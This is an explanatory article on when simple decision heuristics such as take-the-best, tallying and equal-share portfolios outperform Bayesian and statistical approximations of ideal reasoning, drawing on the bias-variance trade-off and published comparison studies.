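# When Heuristic Agents Outperform Approximations of Ideal Reasoning

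## What are heuristic agents, and what would they have to beat?

In decision theory, an ideal reasoner is an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the act with the highest expected utility, however much computation that takes. No person, animal or computer can do this outside very small problems, so every real agent uses a method that takes less computation. One option is a principled approximation, a method derived from the ideal calculation that should come closer to it as data or computing power grow. Another is a heuristic, a rule that ignores part of the available information or skips part of the calculation, and that isn't derived from the ideal. A heuristic agent uses many such rules, each suited to some situations, with no single calculation underlying them. A shopper acts as a heuristic agent when she buys the brand she recognises, joins the shortest queue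 and drives home the way she drove yesterday.

Psychologists, statisticians and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether heuristic agents or approximations of ideal reasoning do better. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things, so it helps to define the terms first.

### The ideal reasoner

Bayes' rule says how much to believe a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d*:

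$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The term *P(h)* is the prior, the probability the agent gave to *h* before it saw the data. The rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data if *h* is true, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one.

Beliefs alone don't settle what to do. For that the agent needs a utility *u*, a number for how good each outcome is, and it scores each act *a* by averaging over the possible states of the world *s*:

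$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid d)\; u(a, s)$$

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this with an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972). A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth left to add. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If he breaks it into the bowl and it is rotten, he loses the five good eggs. If he uses the saucer, he has to wash it whether or not the egg is rotten. His best choice depends on how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer.

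The usual justification for averaging is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent chooses as if it were maximising an expected utility when its preferences between gambles meet three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* states. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, without cycles. Second, if it ranks P above Q above R, it considers some mixture of P and R exactly as good as Q. Third, mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses their order.

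These conditions leave out the cost of thinking, a problem Savage himself recognized. In a 1967 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether a better theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that any attempt would end in paradox. Even checking beliefs for consistency can take an impractical amount of computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² (2¹⁴⁰) combinations of true and false, which a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check.

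### AIXI, the ideal in its most general form

The two formulas leave open which hypotheses the agent should consider and what prior it should give them. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, answers both questions in the most general way. The agent acts in cycles. At step *t* it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, made up of an observation and a reward *r*. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program could simulate. Each environment ν gets a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in *K(ν)*, the length of the shortest program that produces it, so an environment whose program is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times more probable. Adding up the weighted predictions gives a mixture, ξ:

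$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu \propto 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

AIXI is the optimal policy in this mixture:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[ \sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \Big] \, \xi(e_{t:m} \mid \text{history},\, a_{t:m})$$

Here *m* is the agent's lifetime and γ is a discount on later rewards. The nested operations describe a complete look-ahead. For each action, the agent averages over everything that could happen next, assumes it will then act as well as possible, and repeats this until the end of its life. Within ξ, Bayes' rule reduces the weight of environments that gave the history a low probability.

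*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI when all computable environments are weighted by AIXI's prior. Other agents can still get more reward in particular environments. A bad prior can also make AIXI perform very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is nearly sure that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent therefore never departs from the policy and never discovers that it was wrong.

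No one can run AIXI either, because no program computes *K(ν)* for every environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved the stronger result that no procedure outputs provisional answers and eventually settles on AIXI's action. This is partly because no such procedure can always determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. A procedure can settle on an action within some small margin of the best, though one can't tell when it has run long enough. So AIXI can be approximated in principle, but according to Genewein and colleagues, doing so by brute force needs very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains.

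### Satisficing

The best-known alternative to maximising dates from 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon published *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. According to the paper, the classical theory requires a chooser to have a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those values, and definite probabilities. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He instead proposed a procedure that he soon named satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not, so the search tends to end.

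Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards any price of 15,000 dollars or more as satisfactory. This rule doesn't distinguish an offer of 16,000 from one of 25,000, though a rational seller would prefer the second. Simon answered this objection by pointing out that offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Simon also derived the optimal rule for this case, which is to accept any offer above the price the seller could expect if he held out and chose optimally from then on. To compute that price each day, the seller needs the probability distribution of offers for every later day. A real seller doesn't have these distributions, so he starts with a high acceptable price and adjusts it as offers come in.

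A chooser generally doesn't know how much effort a search will take, which makes it hard to rescue maximising by counting that effort and calculating the best moment to stop. Looking for a good option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the search. Simon experimented with two chess positions in which sixteen moves, eight by each player, would allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines.

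### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage defended the theory that Simon attacked, but he saw much the same limits to it. Taken literally, the theory requires a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of his life and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. But they can apply the theory to a small world, which is a simplified problem with a manageable list of states and outcomes.

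Reducing a decision to a small world leaves out things that can affect the choice. Savage imagined a man, Jones, choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. In the small world these are three certain outcomes, but each is really a gamble in the larger world that contains it. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets his holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if he falls ill and needs the money. Savage admitted that he had no criteria for choosing a good small world and thought it might always be a matter of judgment and experience.

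Later writers turned this into a distinction between kinds of problem. They call a problem a small world if all its states and outcomes can be listed, and a large world, a term the economist Ken Binmore introduced, if they can't. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (2019), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer distinguishes two ways a problem can fall outside small worlds. It may be intractable, meaning that no known method solves it in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. For example, a politician who wants the shortest tour of 50 cities has about 3 × 10⁶² routes to choose from. Or it may be uncertain, like planning a picnic, because nobody can list everything that might happen.

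That division is useful, though Savage's text doesn't quite support it, since he used chess and the picnic to make the same point about the size of the task. A shortest tour exists, so one can ask how close a method gets to it. For the picnic, there is no agreed list of states from which to compute a right answer, so a principled approximation can only approach the best choice in somebody's model of the picnic.

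A Bayesian can reply by putting every computable environment on the list of hypotheses, as AIXI does, so that no computable world is too large to be included. But nobody can do the resulting calculation, and the list still has gaps. AIXI is itself incomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI isn't on the list.

### One choice of road, three methods

Suppose a driver can choose between a highway that takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, and a back road that always takes 30. The highway is jammed one morning in five. At the on-ramp she can check for brake lights ahead, which appear on 90% of jammed mornings and 30% of clear ones. She wants to lose as little time as possible.

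This morning she sees brake lights. The exact calculation puts the probability of a jam at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. The highway's expected time is then 32.9 minutes, so she takes the back road. Without brake lights, the probability would be about 3% and the highway would clearly be the better choice.

She could also estimate the answer by sampling. She would imagine ten mornings, each with a 43% chance of a jam, and average the highway times. This gives the wrong road 31% of the time, but the error rate drops to about 3% with a hundred imagined mornings and to nearly zero with a thousand. Sampling is a principled approximation because it converges on the exact answer in this way. It is pointless in a problem this small, but useful when the exact sum has too many terms to write down.

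Or she could take the road that was fastest yesterday, according to her phone. This rule uses no probabilities and ignores the brake lights. More computing power wouldn't change its answer, because the answer isn't an estimate of anything in the ideal calculation.

How well the methods do depends on what causes the jams. Accidents may cause them, with each morning independent of the one before. Or roadworks may cause them, so that the chance of a jam is 90% after a jam and only 2.5% after a clear day, though jams still occur on one morning in five overall. In both cases the calculating driver assumes that mornings are independent.

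| Method | Average minutes, accidents | Average minutes, roadworks | Worst morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 24.8 | 24.8 | 50 |
| Ten imagined mornings | 25.2 | 25.2 | 50 |
| Fastest road last time | 26.8 | 22.6 | 50 |
| Always the back road | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The calculation does better when accidents cause the delays, but the rule of thumb beats it by more than two minutes when roadworks cause them. In the second case, the calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumes independence. An ideal reasoner who knew about the roadworks would make the same choices as the rule every morning, because the highway is a bad bet after a jammed day even without brake lights, and a good bet after a clear day even with them. So a heuristic can match the ideal even though nobody derived it from the ideal, and a faithful calculation can miss the best choice because it started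 from the wrong model.

### What "outperform" can mean

The ideal reasoner is defined to maximize expected utility under its own prior, so no agent can beat it on that measure when computation uses no time or resources. When someone reports that a heuristic won, either the heuristic beat an approximation of the ideal reasoner, the prior fitted the world badly, or the score measured something other than expected utility under that prior.

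The hardest test for a heuristic is a comparison on accuracy alone, with no limit on computation, because saving effort then gives it no advantage. Gigerenzer argues that simple rules sometimes win this test under uncertainty, while many psychologists assume they would always lose because they give up accuracy to save effort. He uses the term "less-is-more effect" for cases where one strategy predicts more accurately than another while using only part of the other's information. His main example is take-the-best, a rule that decides between two options on a single cue.

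Accuracy at equal cost is a different contest, and an easier one for heuristics to win. On a morning with brake lights, going from ten imagined mornings to a hundred saves the driver about 50 seconds on average. If the extra imagining takes longer than that, she should stop at ten. (Bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, makes this idea precise.)

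We can also judge a method by its worst case. One of the classical rules Simon listed is to pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad. By that rule, "always take the back road" is the best method in the table, although it has the worst average. Someone with a plane to catch might reasonably prefer it.

Finally, we can measure an agent's success across many environments. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI gets the top score by definition, so the measure can't show that anything beats the ideal. Genewein and colleagues also note the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters for a system that has to work in ours. For example, the last-time rule would do well in a city full of roadworks, whatever its average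 score across all possible cities.

A claim that one method beats another is therefore incomplete without the environment, the data and the computing budget. The table shows the effect of the environment, and the 50 seconds illustrate the effect of the budget. Data matter because the driver has to estimate her probabilities from them. A newcomer who has recorded only five mornings has a one-in-three chance of having seen no jam. If she then plugs a jam frequency of zero into the formula, she will take the highway whatever the brake lights show. Her average with accidents rises from 24.8 minutes to 26, which wipes out more than half of her advantage over the rule of thumb.

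## How well do simple rules predict against full statistical models?

The newcomer with five recorded mornings has the same problem as anyone who fits a statistical model to a small sample, because numbers estimated from a few observations can be badly wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested such models against rules that require fewer estimated numbers, or none. Most of these tests use paired comparisons, in which a person or program picks which of two objects, such as two cities, has the higher value of some hidden quantity, such as the homelessness rate. The evidence consists of cues, which are facts about each object that tend to correlate with the hidden quantity.

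### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced take-the-best in 1996. In its basic form, each cue has the value 1 if it points to a higher score and 0 if it doesn't. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, break the procedure into three rules:

1. Search rule: look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which one object has a 1 and the other doesn't.
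3. Decision rule: predict that the object with the 1 has the higher score.

If no cue separates the objects, the method guesses. The validity of cue *i* is the share of correct answers it gives when used alone:

$$v_i = \frac{R_i}{R_i + W_i}$$

*R* is the number of right inferences and *W* the number of wrong ones, over all pairs in which the two objects differ on the cue. A validity of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

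Gigerenzer and colleagues illustrate the method with homelessness data on 50 American cities from 1987. The four most valid cues have these values for Chicago and New Orleans:

| Cue, most valid first | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Rent control (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 |
| Vacancy rate (1 = below the median) | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature (1 = above the median) | 0 | 1 |
| Unemployment (1 = above the median) | 1 | 1 |

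Rent control has a validity of 0.90, meaning that when only one of two cities has it, that city has the higher homelessness rate nine times out of ten. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so take-the-best moves on to the vacancy rate. Chicago has a 1 on this cue and New Orleans a 0, so the search stops and take-the-best correctly picks Chicago, which had 6,618 homeless people per million to New Orleans's 2,671. The search never reaches temperature, which would have favored New Orleans.

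Tallying counts the 1s and picks the object with more of them. On these four cues the cities tie at two each, so tallying guesses. When the dataset's other two cues, poverty and public housing, are included, Chicago leads four to three and tallying is also right. Both rules wrongly pick New York over Chicago, because New York has rent control and more 1s, but it had fewer homeless people per million (5,024).

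Take-the-best needs only the order of the validities, and tallying needs only the direction of each cue, which is whether a high value points to a high or low score. Both ignore overlap between cues. If cities with high unemployment usually also have high poverty, poverty adds little once unemployment is known, and a more careful method would allow for that. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test of whether this matters, which used nine cues to make predictions about the populations of 83 German cities. The researchers searched all possible cue orders for the one that made the fewest errors on half of the cities. On the other half, that order predicted worse than the simple order by validity.

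### The contest on 20 datasets

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, predicts almost as well as multiple regression, and sometimes better. Multiple regression computes the weights that best fit a sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, recall that distinguished members of Dawes's conference audiences told him the results were "impossible". The comparison had a flaw, because the researchers tested regression, but not tallying, on new data.

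Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999 and added take-the-best to the comparison. They collected 20 datasets, each with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The quantities to predict included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity at age 18 and the drop-out rates of Chicago high schools. Ten of the datasets came from a regression textbook, so the selection didn't obviously favour the heuristics.

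The researchers split each dataset in half at random. Each method learned its weights, validities or cue directions from one half and predicted every pair in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times per dataset. This procedure, called cross-validation, separates fitting (accuracy on data the method has seen) from prediction (accuracy on new data).

Regression was the most accurate method in fitting, but take-the-best and tallying both beat it in prediction. The reversal was large in the school data, according to figures that Collins's *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings* takes from the original report. Regression was right on 72% of the pairs it was fitted to but 54% of the new ones, hardly better than guessing, while take-the-best went from 65% to 60%. Across all 20 datasets, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while regression and tallying used all the available cues,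 an average of 7.7. When the researchers asked audiences, before presenting the result, to predict how take-the-best would do, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that it would be 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

The winning margin depends on how the researchers coded the cues. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) reports average accuracy on new data for two versions of the contest, one with only yes-or-no cues, as in the city example, and one where take-the-best and regression use the original numbers.

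| Method | Yes-or-no cues | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 76% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 65% | – |

Reducing a city's temperature to "above the median" discards information that regression could have used. With the original numbers, regression catches up with take-the-best, and the less-is-more effect disappears on average. A tie is still impressive for a rule that ignores most of the cues, but it shows only that the extra information didn't help regression on average, not that it did harm. Even on yes-or-no cues, a simple Bayesian method beat take-the-best, scoring 73%.

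### How much data the simple rules need

Some critics objected that take-the-best looks simple only because someone has already ranked the cues. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson calculated that ranking nine cues using 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, because it requires checking each of the 3,403 pairs of cities on every cue.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested the methods with very little training data. They used 19 of the 20 datasets and trained each method on two to ten objects. Tallying was the most accurate with two objects, and take-the-best with the original numbers was the most accurate with three or more. With seven objects, this version of take-the-best reached 74% accuracy, close to the 76% it achieves after training on half of a dataset. Regression on the original numbers did not overtake tallying until it was trained on nine objects.

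Take-the-best's success depended much more on getting the direction of each cue right than on finding the right order. A sample of two objects gave the correct direction of a cue about 60% of the time, and ten objects gave it about 80% of the time. With eight objects or fewer, take-the-best was more likely to misplace all three of the best cues than to put even one of them in its correct position.

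Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, explain mathematically why directions are so easy to learn. Suppose a cue points the right way in a share *p* of pairs. After one informative pair, the learner has the right direction with probability *p*. The learner's next decision is then correct with probability

$$p \cdot p + (1-p)(1-p)$$

because a wrong direction gives the right answer whenever the cue itself misleads. For *p* = 0.8 this comes to 68%, against 80% for someone who knew the direction all along. After three pairs it is already 74%. For any cue, a single pair is enough to reach at least 83% of the accuracy that the cue can ever provide.

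People can often judge the direction of a cue without data. For example, most would guess that a city with high unemployment has more homelessness. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked people to judge the directions of the cues in ten of the datasets. In most of them, take-the-best did about as well with these judgments as it would have after learning the cues from half of the objects.

### Stronger rivals

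Ordinary regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce, because nothing stops its weights from taking extreme values. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, therefore tested take-the-best against other methods on the German cities. One was a neural network, and another was C4.5, a program that builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the data on the most informative cue. Two more compared each new pair with pairs stored in memory.

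Chater and colleagues varied the share of city pairs that the methods could learn from. Take-the-best matched or beat every rival when that share was about 40% or less. With more data, the rivals did slightly better. Chater and colleagues concluded that the methods performed so similarly on this task that the results give no strong reason to think people use take-the-best rather than one of the others.

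Henry Brighton challenged the result for large samples in 2006. As Gigerenzer and Brighton recount, Chater and colleagues had scored every method on all the pairs, including those it had learned from. A method trained on 90% of the pairs had therefore already seen 90% of its test, so the scoring rewarded memorisation. When Brighton repeated the contest and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat all its rivals at every sample size. He found the same pattern in most of the 20 datasets.

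Brighton was right about what the test measured. Testing on the full set of cities can't show how well a method predicts new cases, and the argument was about prediction. Chater and colleagues didn't invent this test, since by their account Gigerenzer and Goldstein had also used it in 1996. It could be fair for someone who mostly compares cities she has already studied.

The models competing with take-the-best were as weak in the new test as before. The neural network had just two hidden units, the internal elements that combine its inputs, and Chater and colleagues used the first training settings they tried, though they report that other settings made little difference. The competing models also had only yes-or-no cues. In a footnote, Chater and colleagues mention a comparison that is more damaging to take-the-best. In 1999 simulations on the same cities, Persson and Juslin found that ridge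 regression beat take-the-best when there was little data, the conditions that should suit the heuristic best. Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, a standard correction that statisticians had used for decades.

Later contests used more datasets and better opponents. Şimşek and Buckmann assembled 63 datasets with between 13 and 601 objects, from fields as different as ecology and sports. After training on half of the objects, the methods had these average accuracies on the rest:

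| Method | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree (CART) | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue, guessing on ties | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

The rule in the fourth row uses only the cue that was most accurate in the training data, yet it comes within 1.3 points of logistic regression. This helps explain why take-the-best does so well on numerical cues. Two cities rarely have the same temperature or unemployment rate, so take-the-best decides almost every comparison on the first cue. With very few training pairs, the ranking changed, and tallying was generally the most accurate method.

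*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) added random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two classes of examples. These were two of the strongest general-purpose methods at the time. Across 56 datasets, the heuristics were on average a few percentage points less accurate than the best method, but in many datasets a heuristic was the most accurate for at least some sample sizes.

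Simple rules usually predict slightly worse than good statistical models, though they do better in a fair number of cases when data are scarce. This result is weaker than the one from 1999, but it is still hard to reconcile with the expectation that ignoring most of the evidence must make predictions much less accurate.

The heuristics also had an advantage in all of these contests because someone had already chosen a few relevant cues. Even Dawes, who championed equal weights, thought people were good at choosing cues. Take-the-best can't start without them. A photograph reaches a computer as millions of pixel values, and no single pixel usefully predicts whether the picture shows a dog. *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, a Behavioral Scientist article that argues for wider use of simple rules, accepts that complex models are probably the right choice for recognising images.

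### Equal shares against optimal portfolios

Investment tests simple rules differently, because economists have spent decades improving the statistical models. In 1952 Harry Markowitz derived the best way to divide money among risky assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and its variance. His method needs an expected return and a variance for every asset and a covariance for every pair, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simple rule, called 1/N, puts an equal share into each of the N assets and needs no estimates.

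*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns. Several of the models were Bayesian methods or other extensions designed to cope with estimation error. None of the 14 models consistently beat 1/N on any of the three measures used, one of which was the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns).

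DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, an earlier draft of the same paper, show what goes wrong with an example of two assets. Both have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. When two assets are equally volatile, the optimal share of the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu_1 - \rho\,\mu_2}{(1-\rho)(\mu_1+\mu_2)}$$

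where μ is the expected return and ρ the correlation. Suppose the investor overestimates the first return slightly, at 9%. The formula then gives (0.09 − 0.0792) / (0.01 × 0.17), or about 6.35. She should put 635% of her money into the first asset and pay for it by selling borrowed units of the second worth 535%. The closer the correlation is to one, the closer the denominator is to zero, and the more the formula magnifies a small error.

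DeMiguel and colleagues then calculated how much data the Markowitz method would need before it could be expected to beat equal shares. With figures typical of the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. In the 2006 draft, they add that optimising should do better when the data cover a long period, when there are few assets, and when the true best portfolio is much better than an equal split. They also say there that they use 1/N as a benchmark and don't recommend it as a strategy.

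Popular writers like the 500-year figure, which Harford (2026) repeats in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, but it applies to an investor who forecasts each asset's return by averaging its past returns. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argued that this forecasting method was the fault in the comparison, because short averages often give absurd forecasts. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, gives one of their examples. In February 2009, the average over the previous five years implied that American stocks would lose 5.66% and bonds would gain about 3%, and nobody who believed that would have held stocks. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or even made-up but plausible returns, the optimised portfolios usually won. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, likewise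 found that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

These replies show that optimising can beat equal shares when the forecasts are good enough. Whether real investors have such forecasts is harder to establish from old data. Collins cites Hsu and colleagues (2018), who attribute most reported cases of beating 1/N to data snooping, in which researchers try many methods on the same history and report those that did well. Collins concludes that he should stop quoting the 500-year figure as established, but also that no one has clearly shown the complex methods to be better.

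Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original comparison with returns up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal shares everywhere, though more of them won on some dataset than in the original. Two of the datasets show how much the result can vary. The figures are Sharpe ratios, and the optimiser had ten years of data for each decision on new months:

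| Portfolio | Industry portfolios (11 assets) | Size and value portfolios (24 assets) |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz, fitted with hindsight | 0.547 | 0.695 |
| Markowitz, on new months | 0.065 | 0.422 |
| Equal shares | 0.221 | 0.194 |

On the industry portfolios, the optimiser loses its whole apparent advantage on new data and scores far below equal shares. On the other dataset, it keeps enough of its advantage to score more than twice as high as equal shares, but that result depends on the measure. The Sharpe ratio doesn't change when an investor doubles all her bets. Gelmini and Uberti also report a measure that takes the size of the bets into account, the certainty equivalent, which is the risk-free return that an investor would consider just as good. By that measure, equal shares did better on both datasets.

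More recent theory describes when an equal split should be hard to beat. According to *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), it has the lowest possible variance if every row of the errors' covariance matrix has the same sum. Many real datasets appear to come close to this condition. The paper also finds that pulling the weights towards equality helps most at short horizons, where estimates are noisy, while optimised weights become more competitive at longer ones. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) adds that equal shares can beat the estimated best portfolio even when an investor who knew the true returns and covariances could do much better.

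Even 1/N leaves the investor to decide what counts as one asset. Collins gives the example of an investor choosing among two bonds and three stocks. If the investor counts five assets, 60% of the money goes into stocks, but if she counts only two, "stocks" and "bonds", 50% does.

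## Why can ignoring information make predictions more accurate?

The optimised portfolios performed worse than equal shares because small errors in the estimated returns produced large errors in the weights. Equal shares are almost never the best split, but they don't change with the sample. Statisticians analyse this trade-off by dividing a method's expected error into parts.

### Bias, variance and noise

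Suppose a researcher wants to predict how much a new drug will help a patient. The true average effect is *μ*, and individual results *y* vary around it with standard deviation *σ*. From a sample of patients she computes a prediction *m*. A different sample would have given her a different *m*, so let *m̄* be the average prediction over all possible samples of that size. Her error on a new patient is the sum of three gaps:

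$$y - m = (y-\mu) + (\mu-\bar m) + (\bar m - m)$$

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because the new patient's deviation from *μ* has nothing to do with the old sample and because *m* equals *m̄* on average. Only the squares remain:

$$E\big[(y-m)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\mu-\bar m)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E\big[(m-\bar m)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

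No method can remove the noise. Bias is the error that remains when we average the predictions over samples, and variance measures how much the prediction changes from sample to sample.

Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1. The rule "always predict 0" ignores the data, so its variance is zero, and its squared bias is 0.04. The sample mean has no bias, but its variance is 1/*n* for *n* patients. Halving the sample mean is a compromise, with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.25/*n*. The table leaves out the noise, which would add 1 to every entry.

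| Patients | Always say 0 | Sample mean | Half the sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

With fewer than 25 patients, the researcher predicts better by ignoring her data than by averaging them, even if the data were free. In general, ignoring the data is more accurate until the number of patients, *n*, reaches *σ*²/*μ*². If the standard deviation *σ* doubles, that threshold rises to 100 patients. If the true effect *μ* is 1 instead of 0.2, the sample mean is more accurate once she has two patients.

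She can't calculate this threshold, because it depends on the effect she is trying to find, so she needs some other reason to think the effect is small. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example. If most untested drugs do nothing, it makes sense to assume that a new one does nothing either. The same assumption would be a poor one for the side effects of aspirin, which is known to affect the body in several ways.

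Halving the mean is best in the middle of the table, and it beats both alternatives from 9 patients to 74. Ridge regression works in a similar way, since its penalty on large weights adds a little bias and removes more variance. (A Bayesian estimate also shrinks the mean, by an amount that depends on the prior and on *n*.)

Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a place whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, and fitted polynomials to samples of 30 noisy readings. A quadratic predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match a cubic exactly. The quadratic was biased because it can't take the shape of a cubic, but this caused less error than the large changes in the degree-10 curve from one sample to the next.

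### Take-the-best against its greedy variant

Low bias can't explain the success of take-the-best, since almost all the models it competes with are flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of choices it makes. Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that take-the-best must have lower variance. To test this, they compared it with a "greedy" variant that differs only in how it orders the cues.

Take-the-best computes the validity of each cue once, over all pairs in the sample. The greedy variant starts with the most valid cue, sets aside the pairs that this cue separates, and recomputes the validities of the other cues on the remaining pairs. It then picks the most valid of the remaining cues and repeats the process. These conditional validities account for overlap between cues. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved that the greedy variant fits known data better. However, it has fewer pairs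 to learn from at every step.

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, compared take-the-best with its greedy variant on data about German city populations, house prices, the biodiversity of Galápagos islands and mammal lifespans. Take-the-best predicted better on all four datasets at most or all sample sizes. On the city data, the greedy variant did about as badly as the decision trees and the other complex methods. Correlations between the city cues ranged from −0.25 to 0.54, so take-the-best gained accuracy by ignoring real relationships.

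The greedy variant can also predict more accurately. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which they knew the true relationship between the cues and the quantity to predict. In the "binary" environment, the cues are the digits of an object's value written in base two. With three cues there are eight objects, worth 0 to 7, and the object worth 5 has the cue values 1, 0, 1. In the "Guttman" environment, the objects form a ranking, and each cue marks every object above a different point in the ranking. These cues are highly correlated, and whenever two objects differ on a cue, the cue correctly indicates which one ranks higher.

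The greedy variant predicted better in the binary environment, and take-the-best did better in the Guttman environment. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both environments, and neither method had appreciable bias.

A small calculation suggests that the greedy variant can identify the correct cue order more easily than take-the-best. In the binary environment with three cues, the validities are 1, 0.75 and 0.625. Take-the-best has to rank the second cue above the third, but 0.75 and 0.625 are hard to tell apart in a small sample. The greedy variant first sets aside the pairs that the first cue separates. Among the remaining pairs, the second cue is right every time and the third only 75% of the time.

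In the Guttman environment, the order of the cues doesn't matter because every cue is reliable. The learner only has to find out the direction of each cue. If there are five objects and she has seen only the second and the fourth, two cues separate them, and take-the-best learns the direction of both. The greedy variant uses one of these cues, has no pairs left to learn from, and doesn't learn the direction of the other.

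The binary result also limits what one can conclude from proofs about heuristics. In that environment, each cue outweighs all later cues combined, so take-the-best provably has no bias. Take-the-best still lost because the proof doesn't cover the errors it makes when it learns the cue order from a sample.

### Environments that suit simple rules

Some features of an environment keep the bias of a simple rule low, and others raise the variance of its competitors.

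In a linear model with weights such as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Researchers call such weights noncompensatory. If the cues are yes-or-no, the later ones can never reverse the choice favored by the first cue that differs between two options, so a rule that stops at that cue makes the same choice as the full weighted sum.

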